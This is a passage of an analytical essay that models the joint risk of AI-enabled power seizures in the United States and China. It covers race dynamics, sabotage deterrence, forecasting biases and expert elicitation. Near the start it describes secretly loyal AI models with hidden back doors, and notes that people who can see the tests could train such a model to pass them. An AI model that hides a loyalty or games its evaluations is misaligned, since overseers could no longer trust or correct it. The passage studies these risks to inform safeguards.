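Rivalry also gives governments a reason to inspect AI systems. Davidson said on AXRP that the US military worries about Chinese attempts to take control of its equipment, and might worry about Chinese spies inside AI companies. An inspector looking for a Chinese back door could also find a loyalty that an American chief executive had hidden in the same system.

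Secrecy inside an AI company can help too. Davidson favours keeping teams apart so that the people who shape a model's behaviour cannot see the tests other staff use to check it. Otherwise they could teach a secretly loyal model to pass. But this protects only against people who rank below whoever oversees all the teams. It does not constrain a chief executive or project director who can see everything, and it leaves the staff who might have raised the alarm knowing less.

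Security therefore protects more against company heads than against presidents, who can openly demand obedient machines. Suppose the American cumulative hazard of 0.105 is split equally between company heads and presidents. If security halves the company heads' share while the race doubles the presidents' share, the American hazard rises to 0.132 and the probability of an event in the United States rises from 10% to 12.3%. With China unchanged, the chance of at least one event across the two countries rises from 28% to 29.9%. If security halves the company heads' share and the race doesn't change the presidents' share, that chance falls to 26.1%.

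Leaders may also choose safeguards that increase their own power. A president who feared a coup by the head of an AI company could put his allies in charge of the leading AI companies. This would make such a coup less likely but give the president the means for a self-coup.

### How far rivalry can move the total

The table shows how the running example changes if rivalry raises or lowers both hazards by 30% throughout the window. The 30% is illustrative, because nobody has measured the effect.

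| Effect of rivalry before any event | United States | China | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| Both hazards 30% higher | 12.8% | 25.2% | 3.2% | 34.8% |
| Both hazards 30% lower | 7.1% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 20.5% |

The first row gives a forecast for each country, made without considering the other. If a race then raises both hazards by 30%, the true chance of at least one event is 6.8 percentage points higher than forecast. Correlation could have added at most 2 points.

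The independence formula still works in every row if the forecaster uses the right national probabilities. The error comes from estimating each country's risk in isolation, so a better correlation coefficient cannot fix it.

Uncertainty about which of the last two rows applies creates a negligible correlation. If the two rows are equally likely, the average chance of at least one event is 27.7%, compared with 27.8% under the independence formula. The true figure, however, is either 34.8% or 20.5%, depending on which row applies.

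The rivalry is a reason to raise the estimates only if they don't already account for it. Davidson's 10% estimate probably includes some of its effect, because his account of a presidential coup starts with tension between the United States and China.

### Whether either government gains from racing

Katzke and Futerman think that both governments would be better off holding back. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers mutual restraint but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Write p for the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice if

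10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p)

which holds when p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. Each government needs only a modest expectation that the other will hold back, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

This threshold depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If the payoff for racing alone were 9, the threshold would be 50%. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of a race have in mind. Katzke and Futerman set this payoff low because the winner would have to avoid a war, then keep control of its superintelligence, then keep its own political system.

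In one hypothetical example, even a cautious American government would race. It believes that if it goes ahead, it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, with human survival at stake. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If it considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back if an agreement with China brought the 20% below 10%.

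The model is less suited to analyzing seizures of power because it treats a state as one player with one set of preferences and counts the concentration of power at home as a loss. It is a loss for most citizens, but it may be the goal of a leader who expects to control the winning system. Such a leader could value winning alone at 12 even if the country as a whole valued it at 2. The people most likely to seize power therefore have the strongest reasons to race, and reassurance about the rival's intentions would not change their minds.

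### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also oppose an American Manhattan Project, but they rely more on threats than on trust. They argue that a state cannot safely bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that kept nuclear powers from attacking one another.

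Rivals could start by spying on an AI project, then secretly corrupt its training data or bribe insiders. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres, and as a last resort strike the buildings with missiles. Putting a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

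Katzke and Futerman agree that rivals would try to stop a project, but they consider this a danger because a government might believe that it could contain a limited attack on data centres, which makes an attack more likely. They add that the race gains little if rivals can keep pace by stealing the project's results, but that rivals have more reason to attack if secrecy prevents theft. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence could fail and compare the danger with missile defences, which threatened the nuclear balance until the United States and the Soviet Union limited them in 1972. Even rumours that a rival was fortifying its data centres could cause alarm.

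They disagree about how often the standoff would break down, which also determines its effect on seizures of power. A standoff that postponed superintelligence would also postpone the most dangerous ways of seizing power. Suppose it lowers both hazards by 30% while it lasts, but a breakdown leads to a war that triples the original hazards for the whole window. The chance of at least one event is then 20.5% if the standoff holds and 62.7% if it breaks down. Deterrence lowers the overall chance below the original 28% as long as the chance of a breakdown is below about 18%, or about 27% if war only doubled the hazards.

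Deterrence may also fail to prevent a domestic takeover. A foreign government has reason to sabotage a project that threatens its survival, but a president who used ordinary AI to take over his own country might pose no such threat. Constant sabotage could even help him, because he could blame foreign agents for any failure and claim emergency powers to deal with them.

### When the first ruler shuts out the rival

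*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", which holds that AI will eventually do AI research itself, so the leader's advantage will grow until nobody can catch up. On this view, the leader could then neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss to itself and force every other country to stop its AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such a monopoly might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime" at home. Amadori and colleagues note that the winner of a race might still be unstable internally.

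Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how one country could outgrow the others peacefully. When economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes do not change. But if AI does most of the work, including research, growth could speed up as an economy gets larger, and the largest would pull further ahead. The post is explicitly speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

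A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose one country has twice the output of another, and each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 80%, and the larger country's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 92%. That share passes 99% after the larger economy has grown about a hundredfold. If both had grown at the same rate, it would still be 67%. The calculation assumes the two countries grow independently, whereas in practice trade and copied technology would help the smaller one keep up.

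Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard. Davidson said on AXRP that he doubts a democratic United States would try, because many of its powerful groups are committed to trade and good relations with allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could base foreign policy only on American interests and order all the companies to charge foreigners as much as possible. A seizure of power could therefore give the country the determination it needs to outgrow the rest of the world.

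Filan, the podcast's host, added that people who stage coups are probably more aggressive than most. He also wondered whether a dictatorship would be less efficient than a democracy and so fall behind. Davidson replied that a dictator might keep markets running and place loyal AI only at the important decision points, though he had not thought this through.

A ruler's ability to shut out the rival would depend mainly on how far ahead the ruler's country was at the time. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that a lead would last longer once AI did the research, because no human staff would be left to leak secrets or spy. The commenter argues that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Control of supply chains could also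 prolong a lead. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and three American companies control more than two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. A ruler in Washington could deny China these resources more easily than a ruler in Beijing could deny them to the United States.

### When the rival centralises in response

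If the lead is small, a seizure of power in one country may instead make one more likely in the other. A takeover in Beijing that gave Xi or a successor complete control over a powerful AI programme would alarm Washington. The president could argue that only a single project under his command could keep up, and many people who would normally object might accept this, much as fear of communism led interwar elites to accept dictators in their own countries.

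Whether a seizure of power in one country would end the race depends on the size of that country's lead. Some people expect it to, because the new ruler would face no competitors at home and, having been willing to seize one country, would probably also be willing to use a large lead to stop the other's AI programme. In a close race, the new ruler would still have a rival abroad, and both sides would have as much reason to hurry as before. The latest public models from the two countries perform similarly, so the second country looks more likely to react than to be shut out, unless AI that does its own research turns a lead of months into one of years.

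The next table assumes that the first seizure changes only the other country's hazard, and only from that moment on.

| After the first seizure | United States | China | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the other country | 10% | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| The new ruler shuts the other country out, and its hazard falls to zero | 9.0% | 19.0% | 0% | 28% |
| The other government centralises, and its hazard triples | 11.8% | 21.6% | 5.4% | 28% |
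| An American ruler shuts China out, but a Chinese seizure triples the American hazard | 11.8% | 19.0% | 2.9% | 28% |

The last row reflects the American advantage in chips and computing. The American probability is the same as in the row above, because in both cases the danger to the United States comes from reacting to a Chinese seizure.

A Chinese population ruled by an American dictator would have lost control of its state outside any lawful procedure, so a forecaster could reasonably count China as a second case of illegitimate power concentration. If half of all first seizures led to domination of the other country, and the rest ended the other country's risk, the chance that both states suffered the event would be 14% if foreign domination counts and zero if it doesn't. The forecaster has to decide whether it counts before giving a figure for both.

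The two outcomes also leave different amounts of foreign pressure, which, as Stead and Hobbs note, has often brought leaders down. After exclusion, one ruler faces no serious rival, whereas after a reaction, two rulers still threaten each other. The mutual threat keeps some pressure on both but adds the danger of war between them.

### The evidence from 2026

In 2026 Anthropic entered a dispute with the Department of War, as the American defence department now calls itself. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI-driven concentration of power will arise. It bears directly on a concern Davidson raised on AXRP in 2025, that a few competing companies would be in a weak position to refuse a president who demanded AI without guardrails.

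Either outcome of such a dispute carries risk. If the government can make a company drop its limits on how its AI is used, a check on the president disappears. If the company can refuse, its unelected chief executive keeps a say over what the armed forces may do. Competition between companies makes a coup by any one of them harder, but it also lets a president turn to whichever company will accept his terms. Rivalry with China strengthens the government's case for unrestricted AI, though a government without a rival might want it too. One dispute is therefore a reason to take seriously the risk that a president could use AI to seize power, but it is little evidence of how much of that risk comes from rivalry with China.

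Other events of 2026 pointed towards restraint. People in the AI industry called for companies to pace development, the White House reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

Pacing would lower the total risk most if both countries did it. If the American hazard fell by 30% and China's stayed the same, the chance of at least one event would be 25.7%, compared with 20.5% if both fell by that much. American restraint might also let China catch up, which would make it harder for either country's ruler to shut the other out. Part of any reduction would only be a delay, because a slower pace moves some of the danger beyond a ten-year window. The delay helps only if governments use the extra time to build safeguards.

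The accord is voluntary, so a company head who intended to seize power could ignore it. It also gives nobody new authority over the president, who is a party to it. It would mainly affect company heads who would never plan a coup but might drift towards one if nobody were watching.

Dialogue between the two governments matters most to the arguments about racing. By Katzke and Futerman's numbers, talks could end a race if they persuaded each government that the other has a better than one-in-nine chance of holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect less from talks, because armed forces want the capabilities that an agreement would restrict, and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Large data centres are easy to see from space, which supports Katzke and Futerman's view for as long as building superintelligence requires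 such centres. But even if inspectors confirmed that neither country was training a forbidden system, they would still not know whom the permitted systems obeyed.

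## How the cases compare, with one combined calculation

The table compares the six cases using the running example, in which the chance of an illegitimate power concentration is 10% in the United States and 20% in China. If the two risks were independent, the chance would be 28% in at least one country and 2% in both. The effect sizes are illustrative figures from each case, so the direction of a change is more reliable than its size.

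| Case | Kind of dependence | Strength of the evidence | US, China | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups since 1950 | Contagion: a first event triples the other country's hazard | Weak, despite a long record | 11.8%, 21.6% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Great powers between the wars | Common shock in one window out of four | Good for new democracies, thin for great powers | 10%, 20% | 26.5% | 3.5% |
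| Government defaults | Common shock with a hazard of 0.05 | Strong for debt, only an analogy for seizures of power | 10%, 20% | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| Democratic decline since 2010 | Trend that raises both hazards by a fifth | Good for the American decline, weak for spread | 11.9%, 23.5% | 32.6% | 2.8% |
| AI technology in several states | Shared uncertainty | Arguments about the technology, no past cases | 10%, 20% | 24.4% | 5.6% |
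| US-China rivalry | Strategic interdependence: both hazards 30% higher | Arguments and simple models, no measurements | 12.8%, 25.2% | 34.8% | 3.2% |

The chance of both is above 2% in every row. The chance of at least one rises above 28% only for the worldwide trend and the rivalry, because these make each country riskier. Common shocks and shared uncertainty lower the chance of at least one, provided the national estimates already include them. Some cases also have a version that lowers the chance of both. For example, a new ruler who shut the rival country out would reduce that chance to zero.

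### Where the cases agree and differ

Seizures of power and defaults cluster in all the historical records, but it is much harder to show that one event caused the next. Miller and colleagues found no more contagion between coups than chance would produce, Leeson and Dean found that neighbours have only a small influence on a country's democracy, and researchers still disagree about whether contagion explains any corporate defaults.

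Contagion after the first event can't change the chance of at least one event, but uncertainty about its strength leaves the chance of both very uncertain. Mussolini's imitators are reason enough not to assume the effect is zero.

The cases differ in how easily the event can be dated. A coup or a default has a date, so researchers can at least check which country's came first, but a slow democratic decline often has none, which makes it hard to tell whether one country followed another. AI could produce either pattern, since a president might replace officials with AI over a decade, or a company head might use an AI system's hidden loyalty on a single day.

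The largest samples also cover coups in poor countries and defaults by companies, not great powers. If long experience of democracy still protects a country as it did in the Depression, the interwar row of the table overstates the link between risk in the United States and risk in China.

### Combining shared uncertainty with a race

Several of these effects could operate together, such as shared uncertainty about AI and a race between the two governments. The earlier example gave a 25% chance that AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials during the window. The American risk is 34% and the Chinese risk 65% if it does, compared with 2% and 5% if it does not. Suppose that racing also raises both countries' hazards by 30%, but only if AI has this ability, because rushed deployment of obedient machines is most dangerous when they can do the work of soldiers and officials.

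The 30% applies to hazards, so the probabilities have to be converted first. A risk p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), which is 0.416 for the United States and 1.050 for China. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.540 and 1.365. Converting back with 1 − exp(−H) gives risks of 41.7% and 74.5%.

If AI has the ability, and the two countries' events are otherwise independent, the chance of both is 0.417 × 0.745, or 31.1%, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.583 × 0.255, or 85.1%. The final figures average over the two possibilities, weighted by 25% and 75%.

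| Can AI replace soldiers and officials? | Probability | United States | China | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and racing raises the hazards | 25% | 41.7% | 74.5% | 31.1% | 85.1% |
| No | 75% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Average | | 11.9% | 22.4% | 7.8% | 26.5% |

The 26.5% result is close to the original 28% because the two effects nearly cancel. Shared uncertainty lowers the 28% to 24.4%, and racing raises it by 2.1 points. A forecaster who put the new national probabilities into the independence formula would get 31.6%, which is 5.2 points too high. The chance of power concentration in both countries rises from 2% to 7.8%.

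Racing adds much less here than in the earlier example, where the same 30% raised the chance of at least one event from 28% to 34.8%. Racing now applies in only a quarter of possible futures, and in those the chance of at least one seizure is already 76.9%. Much of the extra hazard therefore adds a second seizure to futures that would already have one.

This calculation leaves out contagion. If each country's hazard is constant over the window except that it triples once the other country has suffered the event, the chance of at least one event stays at 26.5%, but the chance of events in both countries rises from 7.8% to 14.8%.

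### Which input matters most

The next table varies the strength of the racing effect and the chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials. Each cell gives the chance of at least one event, with the chance of both in brackets.

| Chance that AI has the ability | No racing effect | Hazards 30% higher | Hazards 60% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% (2.3%) | 14.7% (3.2%) | 15.3% (4.0%) |
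| 25% | 24.4% (5.6%) | 26.5% (7.8%) | 27.8% (10.0%) |
| 50% | 41.9% (11.1%) | 46.0% (15.6%) | 48.7% (19.8%) |

Doubling the racing effect from 30% to 60% raises the chance of at least one event by 1.3 percentage points, while doubling the chance that AI has the ability, from 25% to 50%, raises it by almost 20.

The remaining inputs fall between these two. Halving the 34% and 65% would lower the chance of at least one event from 26.5% to 18.4%, and halving the 2% and 5% would lower it to 23.9%. For comparison, halving the 25% would lower it to 16.7%.

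The table may still understate the effect of racing, because a race could bring the technology forward into the window. If racing raised the chance that AI has the ability from 25% to 30%, the chance of at least one event would rise from 26.5% to 30.4%. That increase is nearly twice the one from raising the hazards by 30%. Forecasters should therefore consider how a race affects the speed of AI development as well as the safeguards around it.

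### How people misjudge compound events

Psychological experiments suggest that experts would give unreliable answers if a forecaster asked them directly for the chance of at least one seizure instead of calculating it from its parts.

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), participants chose between gambling on one simple event and on a series of events. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), most people preferred betting on a single draw with a 50% chance of red to betting on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They also preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag that is 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting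 on the single draw, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw and adjust it too little.

An expert making this mistake in the running example might start from China's 20% and stop at 22% or 23%, when independence implies 28%. The error could be larger for the five-state list, where independence implies 38.3%. The same expert might put the chance of both at 5% instead of 2%. Putting that 5% into the correlation formula would give 0.25, even though the expert believed the countries were unconnected. A direct estimate of the chance of both is therefore poor evidence that the risks are linked. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found that people use different strategies in different situations to judge the chance of several events all happening, so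 no standard correction is likely to work.

Even the direction of the error depends on the wording. In *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, Yousif and Keil (2020) asked people to estimate the chance of drawing a jar's one red marble at least once, given as many draws as there were marbles (20, 100 or 300). The chance is about 63% if each marble is put back, but the average estimates were 38% to 42%. Other participants imagined pressing a button 100 times, with a 1-in-100 chance of a prize each time, and 71 of 100 preferred this to a single 65% chance, which was slightly better. Yousif and Keil suggest that people treat the prize as something that must come out eventually, unless they see the marble go back into the jar.

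People also ignore correlation between outcomes. In *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020) studied students who could apply to only two of three schools. In one example, the best school admits anyone who scores at least 50 on a random scale from 0 to 99, the middle school requires 45 on the same test, and the worst takes everyone. A student rejected by the best school has only a 10% chance at the middle one. Applying to both gives a 55% chance of at least one place, compared with 77.5% if the decisions were independent.

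In an experiment with 165 online participants, people should have applied to the two most selective schools 22 percentage points less often when one test decided all admissions, but the actual difference was 3 points. Their choices were consistent with treating the schools' decisions as independent.

This is the same mistake as using the independence formula when the risks have a shared cause. It overstates the chance of at least one event, whereas anchoring understates it. Nobody can tell in advance which error will be larger for a given expert, so it is safer to ask for the component estimates and calculate the combined risk from them.

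### A procedure for estimating the risk

The steps below use the parts that experts can judge most easily. They make the reasoning easier to check, though the inputs remain guesses.

1. Fix the event, the list of states and the window. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) argues for settling the structure of a problem with experts before asking for probabilities, since collecting the probabilities takes a lot of time. The definition should also name observable signs, such as a leader staying in office after losing an election, and the date on which someone will check them.

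2. Ask about shared unknowns. The main one is the chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials by the end of the window. One or two unknowns are enough at first, because three yes-or-no unknowns would create eight possible worlds and require sixteen national estimates for two countries.

3. For each possible answer, ask for each state's risk over the whole window, assuming that no other listed state has suffered the event. This gives the first-event hazards. The estimates should include any effect of racing, since it operates before the first event. Within each answer, combine the states' risks with the independence formula. Then average the results, weighting each answer by its probability.

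4. Ask which common shocks the estimates left out, such as a world war or a severe depression, and add each one once. If the combined example had omitted a shared hazard of 0.05, adding it would raise the chance of at least one event from 26.5% to 30%. Adding it separately for each country would give 33.5%.

5. Ask how a seizure in one state would change the hazard in the others, given the answer about AI. Then report the chance of at least one event, the chance of both and the national probabilities.

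Some experimental evidence supports asking about the shared unknown before asking about the countries. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann 2019), participants estimated a number from four messages, which in one condition partly repeated the same source. In one task, the original signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One message was the 12 itself, and the other three averaged it with each of the other signals, so anyone who took the messages at face value would answer 9.88. Answers differed significantly between the two conditions in nine of the ten tasks. Tripling the payment for accuracy did not help. When each participant saw both the repeated and the unrepeated versions, most answered correctly, which suggests they could do the sums once they noticed the repetition.

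Those participants were combining evidence, not forecasting linked events, so the experiment supports the order of the questions only by analogy. It applies more directly to pooling estimates. Davidson gave his 10% estimate in two interviews, and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* is a rebroadcast of the Future of Life Institute interview. Averaging all three as separate opinions would count his guess three times.

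Splitting the question also lets specialists stick to what they know. *Causal Modeling* (2013) considers two processes that are correlated although neither causes the other. An expert on one would probably say, correctly, that the other has no effect on it, and the model would then omit the correlation. The remedy is to trace the correlation to earlier events that affect both processes, and to ask each expert how their own process responds to those events. An AI researcher could therefore estimate the chance that AI replaces soldiers, and an expert on the Chinese Communist Party could estimate the risk in Beijing if it does, without either having to estimate a correlation between Washington and Beijing.

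The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar approach between May 2022 and October 2023 in its study *Conditional Trees*. It asked experts on AI risk to draw simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. According to Metaculus, which opened ten questions linked to the study in 2024, 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters took part. The study was meant to find informative questions, so it does not prove that conditional forecasts are more accurate. But the method suits questions that ordinary forecasting handles poorly. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* lists questions about the very long run and about disruptive technology, and the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power can involve both.

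*Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) reports that the concept of conditional probability is the main difficulty for experts without statistical training, and recommends asking about only one condition at a time. The question "If AI can replace soldiers and officials, what is the chance in China?" follows that advice, but adding "and if the United States is racing, and if there has been a war over Taiwan" would bring it to three conditions.

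Forecasters should compare the results with direct answers to the overall question. A 2007 review, *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, recommends asking for both unconditional and conditional assessments and giving experts frequent feedback. If an expert says 10% for the United States overall but gives conditional answers that average 11.9%, the expert should see the difference and decide which answers to change.

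For two states, the chance of at least one event plus the chance of both must also equal the sum of the national probabilities. In the combined example, the first sum is 26.5% + 7.8% and the second is 11.9% + 22.4%, and both equal 34.3%. This check is worth doing because Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) cite recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. But the sums can match even if every figure rests on the same mistake, such as an exaggerated view of what AI will be able to do.

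### When the chance of both matters more

How much the chance of seizures in both countries matters depends on how much harm the second would add. If the first country were so far ahead in AI that its new ruler could dominate everyone else, a second seizure would add little, and the chance of at least one seizure would matter most. If the two countries were close, the one still under its old system would limit what the new ruler could do abroad. Even a China under collective party leadership, which would not defend American elections, could stop an American dictator from controlling the rest of the world. After seizures in both countries, neither leading power would be left to act as that kind of check.

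Counting a double seizure as worse than a single one can reverse a comparison. Under independence, the original example has a 26% chance of exactly one seizure and a 2% chance of two. The combined example has an 18.6% chance of exactly one and a 7.8% chance of two. It has a slightly lower chance of at least one seizure (26.4% versus 28%), but it is worse overall if a double seizure is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a single one.

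The choice also affects which safeguards look worthwhile. In the combined example, halving the chance that AI gains the ability within the window reduces the chance of at least one seizure to 16.7% and the chance of both to 4.0%. Keeping the chance that AI gains the ability at 25% but halving the 34% and 65%, for instance with better controls on who commands military AI, gives 18.4% and 2.2%. Delay therefore does more to reduce the chance of at least one seizure, while the controls do more to reduce the chance of both.

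If only the United States adopts the controls, its 34% falls to 17% and China's 65% stays the same. The chance of at least one event falls only from 26.5% to 25.2%, because most of the risk comes from China. The chance of events in both countries nearly halves, from 7.8% to 4.1%. An American government that looked only at the chance of at least one event could wrongly conclude that its own safeguards hardly mattered.
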